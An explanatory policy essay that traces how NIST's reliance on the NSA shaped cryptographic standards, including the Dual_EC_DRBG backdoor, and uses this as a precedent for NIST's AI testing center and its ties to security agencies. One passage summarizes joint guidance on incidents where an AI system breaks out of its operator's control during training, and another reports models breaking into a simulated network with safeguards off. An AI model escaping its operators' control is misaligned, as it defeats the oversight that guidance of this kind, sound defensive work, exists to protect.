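# NIST, the NSA and Cryptographic Standards as a Precedent for AI Institutes

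## NIST, the NSA and cryptographic standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and publishes encryption standards, which specify how to scramble data so that only the intended reader can recover it. US law requires only US civilian agencies to follow them, but banks, browser makers, phone makers and some foreign governments use them too. For fifty years NIST has taken advice on these standards from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and therefore also breaks encryption. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a set of documents. Reporters and cryptographers concluded from them that the NSA had planted a backdoor, or hidden weakness, in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST recommended. Since 2023 NIST has also housed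 a center that tests advanced AI models, and the NSA takes part in that testing.

### What a cryptographic standard is

An encryption system consists of an algorithm, which is the method, and a key, which is a secret number the method uses. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that the algorithm should be public and only the key secret, because publication lets outsiders look for flaws. They consider a system strong if an attacker can do no better than try every possible key.

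A cryptographic standard specifies an algorithm down to the exact form of its input and output, so that different systems can work together. When a customer in Frankfurt opens the website of a shop in Chicago, her browser and the shop's server must run the same cipher, bit for bit, or neither can read what the other sends. TLS, the protocol that protects web browsing and email, carries such traffic between countries that "do not necessarily trust each other" (Kostyuk and Landau 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*) and that may not trust the author of the standard either. A country can write a cipher for its own use, but its firms still need a common one for dealing with foreigners.

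Hardly any of these users can tell whether the cipher is good. Text from a weak cipher looks as garbled as text from a strong one, and the software runs just as well. A tiny design change can make a secure algorithm insecure, and it takes specialists, often working for years, to discover the flaw. Random-number generators are a good example. Keys must be unguessable, but physical sources of randomness are too slow to supply all the keys that modern communications need, so computers stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that should be indistinguishable from chance. Anyone who can predict the sequence can work out the keys, however strong the cipher, while the numbers still look random to the user.

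Users of a cryptographic algorithm rely on its author's competence and good faith, and on knowing that independent experts have tried and failed to break it. Kostyuk and Landau therefore say that any cryptographic standard must have lasting strength and be publicly evaluated. Cryptographers call an algorithm "snake oil" if no outsider has examined it.

### How a measurement agency came to write them

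NIST, which was the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, is not a regulator. It does measurement science, test methods and technical standards, the work that lets an industry turn a prototype into a product that fits with everyone else's. (For simplicity the name NIST covers the Bureau here too.)

NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, became involved in encryption through its work on government computers. The Brooks Act of 1965 gave it the task of advising federal agencies on data processing, and by the early 1970s the government wanted a standard method of protecting sensitive data in its civilian agencies. The NSA was the obvious author because it had the expertise, but it was unwilling to make its design techniques public, as a standard would require. The job went to NIST, which asked for proposals in 1973. NIST had no cryptographers on its staff, so the NSA evaluated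 the entries. Much of the later trouble goes back to this arrangement, in which a civilian agency put its name on the standard while an intelligence agency had most of the knowledge.

The Computer Security Act of 1987 wrote the division of labor between NIST and the NSA into law. In 1984 President Reagan ordered the protection of "sensitive, but unclassified" information across the executive branch and its contractors, and some members of Congress thought he was intruding on their authority. The Act made NIST responsible for the security standards of federal computer systems, including cryptography, and directed it to draw on the NSA for "technical advice and assistance". It did not specify how much weight NIST should give that advice.

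NIST still has a duty to consult the NSA, although the Act is no longer in force. In the rules of procedure it adopted after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, NIST (2016) lists the NSA among the bodies it must consult by statute, along with the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy. It adds that technical staff from NIST and the NSA meet every month. NIST could not end the relationship on its own.

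NIST had a reputation in industry for fairness. At a House hearing in 2000, Carl Cargill, who directed standards work at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, described it as an "impartial, empowered, and very competent observer". He contrasted it with industry consortia, where people always wondered what the other members stood to gain. Representative Constance Morella said she would call it an "honest broker", and the phrase stuck. NIST's lack of regulatory power helped, since companies take part in standards work more readily when the host cannot punish them. Cargill was a friendly witness, though, and his praise is evidence only of NIST's reputation in standards work generally. Its standing in cryptography had been far weaker just a few years earlier, when it approved encryption rules that almost every outside commenter opposed.

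### FIPS, Special Publications and product validation

NIST publishes its cryptographic work mainly in two series. Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) cover basic building blocks, such as ciphers and digital signatures. Each one needs the approval of the Secretary of Commerce and a formal announcement in the Federal Register, and it is mandatory for federal systems outside national security. Special Publications usually cover methods that build on those blocks, including random-number generators. NIST issues them on its own authority with a notice on its website, which may take less time. NIST puts drafts of both out for public comment and says federal agencies are required to use both. Neither binds private companies or foreign states.

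These documents affect the market through product validation. NIST runs a validation program jointly with Canada's Communications Security Establishment, which, like the NSA, both intercepts communications and protects them. A vendor hires an accredited independent laboratory to test its cryptographic module, the part of a product that does the encrypting. *Annex C* (Easter and French, 2012) states that federal agencies in both countries accept modules that conform to FIPS 140-2, the security standard for such modules. Informing federal procurement is still one of the program's purposes, according to *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Regenscheid, 2026).

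These rules spread abroad in several ways. US suppliers build for the federal customer and sell the same product worldwide. International standards bodies also include NIST's algorithms in their own standards. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), NIST's main cipher since 2001, is the preferred cipher in the Wi-Fi standard, and version 1.2 of TLS requires it. A firm in Seoul or Munich that wants its product to work on the internet ends up implementing a US federal standard, even though no law requires it to.

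The quality of NIST's standards and the lack of a rival also help explain their worldwide use. Kostyuk and Landau argue that no other body combines NIST's legal mandate, money and access to the world's cryptographers. European governments tend to treat cryptography as a matter of national security, which lies outside the European Union's powers, and the ciphers that Japan's evaluation committee recommends are little used outside Japan. One senior cryptographer from Asia told them that the algorithms NIST chooses are used all over the world. Many of their interviewees work with NIST or take part in its competitions, so their views may be somewhat too favorable, but the worldwide use of AES is evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions.

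### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA intercepts and reads other people's communications (signals intelligence) and protects the US government's own (information assurance). Weak encryption in foreign hands helps with the first job, but the second benefits from encryption that nobody can break.

When each government built its own secret cipher machines, an agency could attack foreign machines and strengthen its own with little conflict between the two jobs. A public standard removes that separation. A bank that the NSA wants to protect and a foreign ministry whose messages it wants to read may both use the same algorithm, from the same document, in products from the same vendor. Advice that strengthens or weakens the standard therefore does the same to the security of both.

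The NSA has an interest both in reading encrypted communications and in having secure encryption. In 1999 a retired senior CIA officer complained to the reporter Seymour Hersh that fiber optics and encryption were badly hurting the NSA's collection. In 2003 the NSA approved AES, a NIST standard that was also spreading through commercial products, for protecting classified information. It therefore needs at least some of NIST's standards to be sound.

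A backdoor seems to resolve the conflict by letting the NSA read foreign traffic without exposing its own side to other spies, since the encryption still resists anyone who lacks the secret. This works only as long as nobody else finds or copies the way in. If the backdoor becomes public, much of the damage falls on NIST, because its name is on the standard.

Outsiders also cannot easily know whether the NSA's advice comes from its signals intelligence side or its information assurance side. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to form a joint working group, with the NSA's deputy director for information security as its point of contact. According to Kostyuk and Landau, the NSA instead filled that post with someone from signals intelligence until 1997, when Brian Snow, technical director on the information assurance side, became co-chair. NIST concedes in its 2016 rules that there is a "possibility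 for tension" between its mission of promoting strong cryptography and the national security missions of other agencies.

### The story in outline

- 1973–1977: NIST calls for an encryption algorithm. IBM submits one, the NSA evaluates it and presses for a shorter key, and the result becomes the Data Encryption Standard (DES).
- 1993–1994: The government proposes the Clipper chip, an NSA design under which federal agencies would hold the keys. NIST approves it, although 318 of 320 public comments oppose it.
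- 1997–2001: NIST runs an open international competition to replace DES. A Belgian design wins and becomes AES.
- 2006–2007: NIST recommends Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted, as one of four random-number generators. Two cryptographers then show how a backdoor in it could work.
- September 2013: Newspapers report from Snowden's documents that the NSA has been weakening encryption standards. Within days NIST advises against using the generator.
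- 2014–2016: NIST withdraws Dual_EC_DRBG, submits to an outside review, and adopts new rules on transparency and on contributions from the NSA.
- 2023: The Commerce Department sets up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced AI models. In June 2025 the department renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### A Special Publication, not a FIPS

Barker and Kelsey (2006) specified Dual_EC_DRBG in Special Publication 800-90, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*. The algorithm never had a FIPS of its own, though some scholars call it a FIPS, as Kostyuk and Landau do throughout an otherwise careful article.

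The mistake is easy to make because a FIPS was involved, through validation. FIPS 140-2 has an annex that lists the random-number generators NIST accepts in a validated module. Easter and French record in the annex's revision history that Special Publication 800-90 was added on 24 January 2007, and the October edition, *Annex C* by Campbell and Easter (2007), cites a revised text from that March. On 14 November 2007 NIST released software for testing whether products implemented the publication's generators correctly. A vendor could now build Dual_EC_DRBG into a product and obtain a certificate under a mandatory federal standard.

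Kostyuk and Landau report that the NSA pressed for approval, saying it had devices running the algorithm and needed FIPS validation for them. For that, the algorithm had to be on the approved list, and inclusion in a Special Publication was enough to put it there.

The correction also changes the account of how the generator spread. It did not need the Secretary of Commerce's signature, so it went through the less demanding of NIST's two procedures. Agencies did not have to choose it, because the same publication offered three other generators and the annex listed older methods. SecurityWeek reported that when NIST withdrew the algorithm, it noted that most of the modules containing it implemented more than one generator and that some used another by default. A customer's exposure therefore depended largely on which generator the vendor had enabled.

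### Why AI testing at NIST invites the comparison

CAISI evaluates advanced AI models, some of them before release. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of federal agencies that includes the NSA. People who rely on CAISI's findings are in much the same position as users of a cipher. A hospital or foreign ministry that buys access to a model cannot determine for itself whether the model would help someone break into a power grid, so it has to decide how far to trust a US agency's answer.

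The NSA's interests plausibly conflict here too. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the agency repair American systems and break into foreign ones, and the two uses may call for different advice about what to test, what to publish and what to have the developer fix. As with encryption, the published result would carry NIST's name.

NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG in full, so cryptographers with no access to the NSA could study it and warn about it six years before Snowden's disclosures. Tests of AI models can be harder to check, because outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that its developer has not released, and they may never learn what a classified test measured.

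## The AI testing center at NIST and its ties to the security agencies

NIST's center for testing AI models has had three names since 2023. Until mid-2026 it led the government's tests of advanced models, with help from security agencies including the NSA. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency the lead on tests of hacking ability. The center stopped publishing its assessments at about the same time. Official documents show fairly precisely who received which task, but there is little evidence of the reasons, or of who told the center to do what, beyond the accounts of unnamed officials in press reports.

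### Open tests for NIST, secret tests for the NSA

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. Its job was to develop and run tests of what advanced models can do and what harm they could cause. Like NIST, it had no regulatory powers, and it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed.

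In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover all the leading developers, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Biden's national security memorandum on AI, of 24 October 2024, divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. The institute became the developers' main contact in government and was to lead unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of AI systems to act on their own. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid, systematic classified tests of how far a model could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The Department of Energy was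 given nuclear and radiological risks. The NSA had opened the AI Security Center only a year earlier, in the part of the agency that protects systems, so the staff testing models for hacking ability formally belonged to the agency's defensive side.

A month later, on 20 November 2024, the institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce, which was to put the memorandum into practice. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

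- from the Defense Department, the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- from Homeland Security, CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), which defends civilian government networks;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The institute chaired the group. Members were to work together to develop tests, assess risks and carry out "red-teaming" exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Their work ranged from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to a note that NIST added to the announcement. The announcement contains no rule on what a member agency may do with what it learns about a model. This matters most for the NSA, because it both gathers intelligence and protects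 government systems.

### CAISI and the agreements of May 2026

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained in place. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. The center officially became industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and it continued to chair TRAINS.

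CAISI also published work that outsiders could read and dispute. In September 2025, for example, it released an evaluation that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on performance, cost and security.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the terms NIST described, government evaluators may test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can join through TRAINS (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST said the new agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

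Developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model normally refuses to help write malware or culture a pathogen, so testing it shows how well the refusals work but little about what the model could do without them. The government wants to know this because someone may later find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them. The test versions are also more dangerous than the commercial product, and more useful to an attacker.

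Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that the agreements also inform the government about "the state of international AI competition". Microsoft signed a similar agreement with CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

Before June 2026, NSA staff could already take part, through TRAINS, in classified tests of unreleased models that lacked their usual safeguards. But CAISI held the agreements with the companies and chaired TRAINS.

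### What Executive Order 14409 assigns to whom

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its passages on testing are short.

| Task | Who carries it out | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain classified tests of AI models' cyber ability | Treasury, NSA, CISA | The National Cyber Director (for the White House chief of staff), the president's science adviser, NIST (for the Commerce Department) |
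| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA, other Defense Department officials as appropriate |
| Design a voluntary framework for access to models | Treasury, NSA, CISA, with AI developers | As for the classified tests |
| Select "trusted partners" for early access | Developers together with "the Federal Government" | The order names no agency |
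| Run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA, CISA |

The order does not mention CAISI. It mentions NIST once, as the channel through which the agencies consult the Commerce Department, but does not include it in the list for the threshold. The order also does not name a lead agency among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, although the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first among those responsible for the classified tests.

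The NSA director's role depends on how one reads a single sentence. It follows a clause about determining "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, and provides that the director shall make "such a determination". Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. A developer who wants to know whether a model meets it must ask "the Federal Government", which could be any of several offices. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reads the sentence more broadly, as also giving the director the final word on each model. The difference may be small in practice, because few people outside the agency will be able to apply a secret threshold.

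Biden's memorandum routed the NSA's work through its AI Security Center. Trump's order gives the decision to the agency's director, who oversees both interception and protection.

The "trusted partners" are organizations that will get a covered model before its general release to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The obvious candidates are companies that run critical infrastructure. A developer that joins the framework may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Under the order, developers and the government select these partners together, but there are no criteria for the choice. A place on the list could be valuable to a bank or a power company, which would see the strongest models before its competitors and criminals.

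The order does not provide for publishing results. The agencies are to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and their access to a model is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. A classified process also sets the threshold for covering a model, so outsiders may not learn that a model is covered, and if they do, they cannot check why.

The order's tests concern only cyber ability, so it does not move CAISI's work on chemical and biological weapons to anyone else. Trump also added a clause that rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. It is less certain how voluntary participation is in practice. Among the administration's other approaches, the Congressional Research Service mentions a requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests that Congress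 may want to examine how such steps affect companies' willingness to take part.

### The halt to publication

The week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing "people familiar with the matter", that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies carried out the order. White House officials also had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Internal testing continued. The Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

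The same people described a quarrel inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model testing, and some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control. Others were annoyed with him because they thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but the Journal quotes no denial from her.

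It is now well established that CAISI stopped publishing assessments. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported the halt as fact in November and added that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had ceased. The claim that Cairncross gave the instruction, and the reason for it, still depend on the Journal's unnamed sources. If the halt was meant to last only until the agencies had carried out the order, at least part of the reason for it ended on 3 August, when the White House declared the testing framework finished.

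The Journal also reported that a national security memorandum, which the White House had published the week before, mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI. Judging by the date, this was National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of its directives tells the defense and energy secretaries, the intelligence director, and the head of the NSA, acting through its AI Security Center, to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The directive does not include the Commerce Department, which fits the Journal's account. However, a memorandum about the use of AI for national security would naturally be addressed to security officials, so an omission there is weaker evidence than the order's own division of tasks.

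The White House had begun to intervene in CAISI's affairs before June. In April it asked the center's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days. Some officials told the Journal they attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Associated Press says only that he was hired and then fired within days. A senior Commerce official later told the news site The Information that Lutnick had also invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage CAISI jointly with him that month. Reuters relayed the claim in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published by CNA.

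The next director, Chris Fall, was in the post when NIST announced the May agreements. The Associated Press reports that the dismissed director's replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the director of NIST has also been the center's acting head.

### A secret framework and the NSA's wish for "all" models

On 3 August 2026, two days after the order's deadline, the White House announced that the voluntary framework was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures the testers would use, or when companies would start. More than five weeks later the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order had required secrecy only for the tests.

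Late that month the NSA's deputy director spoke publicly about the program. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing and that the deputy director would not say which companies were participating. The order provides for access only to models above the threshold, and only when a developer offers them, so the remark about "all" models is best read as a statement of what the NSA would like. It still counts for more than most of what is known about the agency's intentions, because a senior official made it on the record.

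Meanwhile, NIST began a more public kind of testing with the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform it announced in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the platform as providing "exclusive data" to grade models' performance in select areas. "Exclusive" presumably means that developers have not seen the test material in advance. Testers usually withhold questions because a model that saw them in training can score well without being good. Grading performance is close to NIST's traditional work in measurement, but it does not replace CAISI's reports on what an attacker could do with an unreleased model.

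### The Super Intelligence Force and the center's new masters

In September Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to do the same. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, describes NASA rushing to change its documents and computer systems to match. NIST's page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (CAISI here refers to the center under either name.) The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

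On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department or NIST, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Trump described the force's task as keeping America in the lead and dealing with companies, consumer and religious groups and infrastructure operators. He did not mention testing models, so the force may have little to do with it.

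Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that the reason was trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two unnamed former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, which neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed. Reuters could not reach them in October, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Critics fear that politics could now affect the center's findings, while others expect the center to gain influence and money.

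*White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported in November that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross. A person familiar with the change said that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the post. The order assigns the consulting role on the NSA's threshold to the office rather than to a particular person, so Davies inherits it.

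It is therefore unclear who runs the tests at the end of 2026. The order gives the classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. But a Reuters report carried by CNA still gives CAISI a role in testing models before deployment, and CAISI itself made the May agreements with the companies. The framework should settle this, but it was still secret when reporters last asked about it in September.

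### What the agencies have published since

CAISI still publishes some guidance. On 16 October 2026 it, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA jointly recommended ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI system breaks out of its operator's control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes them. They include giving a system no more access than its task needs, being able to cut it off quickly, starting or resuming a training run only once the developer's leadership is satisfied with the safeguards, and using independent external auditors. The agencies distinguish these incidents from ordinary breaches, in which somebody attacks a computer system. An incident counts only if the AI system itself takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Actions that an attacker tricked it into are excluded.

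The document is typical NIST guidance and builds on NIST's own cybersecurity publications. It contains advice for developers but no findings about any particular model, so it doesn't contradict the Associated Press's report three weeks later that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. By then CAISI and the NSA's center could evidently issue a joint document, but assessments of individual models had not reappeared.

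On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not identify the cryptography and, after examining the matter with the companies, saw no immediate and widespread threat. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that on the same day the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption. The two assessments are compatible, but neither gives much help to a bank deciding whether to replace its systems this year. NIST writes the standards the bank would use to replace them, but its name was not on the statement. It may well have been involved behind the scenes, as it is by law when federal encryption standards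 change.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has worked with the defensive arm of a spy agency and made its findings public. On the same date, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported the institute's latest results, for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the institute had built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the Centre's deputy technical chief warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. Money may be part of the difference between the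 two countries, since CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has.

### Bills on the center's legal status

One commerce secretary set up CAISI and another renamed it, and because no statute establishes it, a third could close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill to put the center into law, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026, about three weeks after Trump's order. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed lifting a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both amendments when it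 became clear that nobody yet knew the right figures.

Two later bills take different approaches. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. It would have NIST work with industry to write voluntary standards for protecting AI models from foreign exploitation and for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* says that NIST would have to publish the standards. The bill would give NIST no testing role.

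The American AI Security Act would go much further than Trump's order and would favor the NSA. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, but developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information on their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether a model posed serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The NSA would then also take on weapons risks that Biden had assigned to the civilian institute for unclassified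 testing.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December, and any that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then take over. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect them to be active on AI but find their plans unclear. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill she had worked on with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. In June the two were also drafting a larger package that would have put CAISI into law and set federal limits on state AI laws.

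## Three views of how an AI institute should deal with the NSA

Congress could keep CAISI at NIST, as Obernolte's bill would, or make developers hand their models to the NSA, as the American AI Security Act would. The choice reopens an older dispute about how a civilian agency should work with one that also gathers intelligence. Some people want to keep the two agencies well apart. Others would keep the NSA as an adviser if NIST publishes the advice and feels free to refuse it. The Trump administration has given the security agencies the lead, at least in testing models for hacking ability.

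The most detailed arguments for separation and for cooperation date from 2014. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, NIST's board of outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recruited seven experts to examine how the agency wrote encryption standards. Federal law on advisory committees did not let them issue a joint report, so they wrote separately. The board attached their papers, which record their disagreements, to the recommendations it gave NIST that July.

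None of the seven experts was writing about AI, and two proposals for AI testing start from other precedents. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) compares a testing center at NIST with the agency's accuracy rankings of facial recognition software. The Federation of American Scientists uses FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, as its model. Some online discussions do make the direct comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG, and one suggestion there is that international groups should write the criteria for AI tests, because a spy agency can subvert a single country's standards body. Applying the experts' 2014 arguments about ciphers to CAISI is therefore an inference, and some of them might not accept it.

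### Keep the agencies apart

Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer and co-inventor of the RSA encryption algorithm, told NIST that, judged on technical skill alone, the NSA belonged at the top of any list of advisers, but that it no longer appeared to be "a fully trustworthy partner". The agency has to gather intelligence as well as protect information, and a standard that "only NSA could break" would let it do both. Rivest thought it highly likely that Dual_EC_DRBG was designed to be such a standard. He wrote that a democracy could in principle choose that trade-off openly, though he doubted that Americans ever would, and that the NSA had no right to make the choice for them secretly.

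Rivest wanted NIST to do more of the work itself and the NSA to bear the burden of proof. NIST had a handful of cryptographers, and he suggested a first goal of about 40. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA which existing standards would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the agency knew about them. If the NSA refused to answer, he thought NIST should treat any standard with significant NSA input as tainted and replace it early, unless cryptographers accepted a proof of its security. NIST and NSA staff had written one group of standards together. Rivest thought NIST should have written them alone, "with at most a review by the NSA", but he did not ask NIST to end all contact with the agency.

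Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the same panel, would have kept the NSA as an adviser, but one of his points supports keeping it at a distance. He wrote that NIST would have been wrong to let the NSA supply the generator's constants even if the agency had been entirely honest, because the appearance of a possible backdoor made people less willing to adopt the standard. Vint Cerf of Google similarly wrote that NIST must not be subject to an NSA veto or appear to be.

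Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who was not on the panel, was harsher in the cr.yp.to blog's *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014). NIST had ignored serious objections to DES, to its digital signature standard and to Dual_EC_DRBG, he wrote, so why should cryptographers believe that it wanted their feedback? He also doubted that a backdoor would stay in the NSA's hands, given how many contractors held Top Secret clearances. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, but he asked whether anything required it to accept secret input. He proposed that NIST record everything that passed between the two agencies and publish it immediately. Bernstein called this only a first step, because the NSA could still pay third parties to carry its messages. (He disclosed that he had received three grants from NIST.)

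Civil-liberties groups made the same argument about the NSA's two missions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote that the agency's protective work often conflicts with its interception work, and that a presidential review group had recommended separating the two, which nobody had yet done. According to SecurityWeek, EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than a dozen other groups called on NIST to "publicly and irrefutably commit itself to independence from the NSA's signals intelligence mission". Access Now, a digital-rights group that wrote to NIST with eleven others, said the NSA often gives its protective work lower priority than surveillance.

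The House of Representatives partly agreed with them. In 2014 it passed a bill that would have removed NIST's duty to consult the NSA on encryption standards, according to Access Now. The bill cannot have become law in that form, since NIST's 2016 rules still list the duty.

The case for keeping CAISI away from the NSA is less developed. Brookings wants Congress to make the testing center permanent and staff it with "well-compensated, nonpartisan technical experts", but it does not discuss the NSA. In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asks that outside evaluators have enough independence, access, expertise and resources. In debates about AI, "independence" often means independence from the companies that build the models, whereas the worry in 2014 was about NIST's independence from the NSA.

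Still, the argument is easy to extend. Suppose that CAISI and the NSA test a model together and CAISI reports nothing alarming about its hacking ability. A foreign ministry reading the report cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or found something the NSA would rather use than disclose. If CAISI had designed and run the tests with its own staff, the ministry would have less reason to wonder. Following Rivest, CAISI might then ask the NSA to review the tests, but the two would not run them jointly.

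### Cooperate on the record

Others on the panel thought that NIST had gone wrong by deferring to the NSA, and that it could stop deferring without cutting off contact with the agency. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, who had watched these disputes since the 1970s, told NIST that it would be "shortsighted" not to use the NSA's knowledge. His main example was DES. The NSA was involved in unexplained changes to the cipher's substitution tables, and outsiders suspected for years that the changes had weakened it. Cryptographers eventually concluded that the changes protected DES against a method of attack that academic researchers discovered only later. Felten added that the NSA had corrected a flaw in an early NIST hash function, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. If NIST had refused all advice from the agency, it would have published weaker standards in both cases.

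The Visiting Committee said that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able "to assess it and reject it when warranted". NIST needs its own experts to do this, so the committee, like Rivest, asked for more of them. The two camps are closer on this point than their labels suggest. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) summarized the review as a call to hire more cryptographers and reduce NIST's reliance on the NSA.

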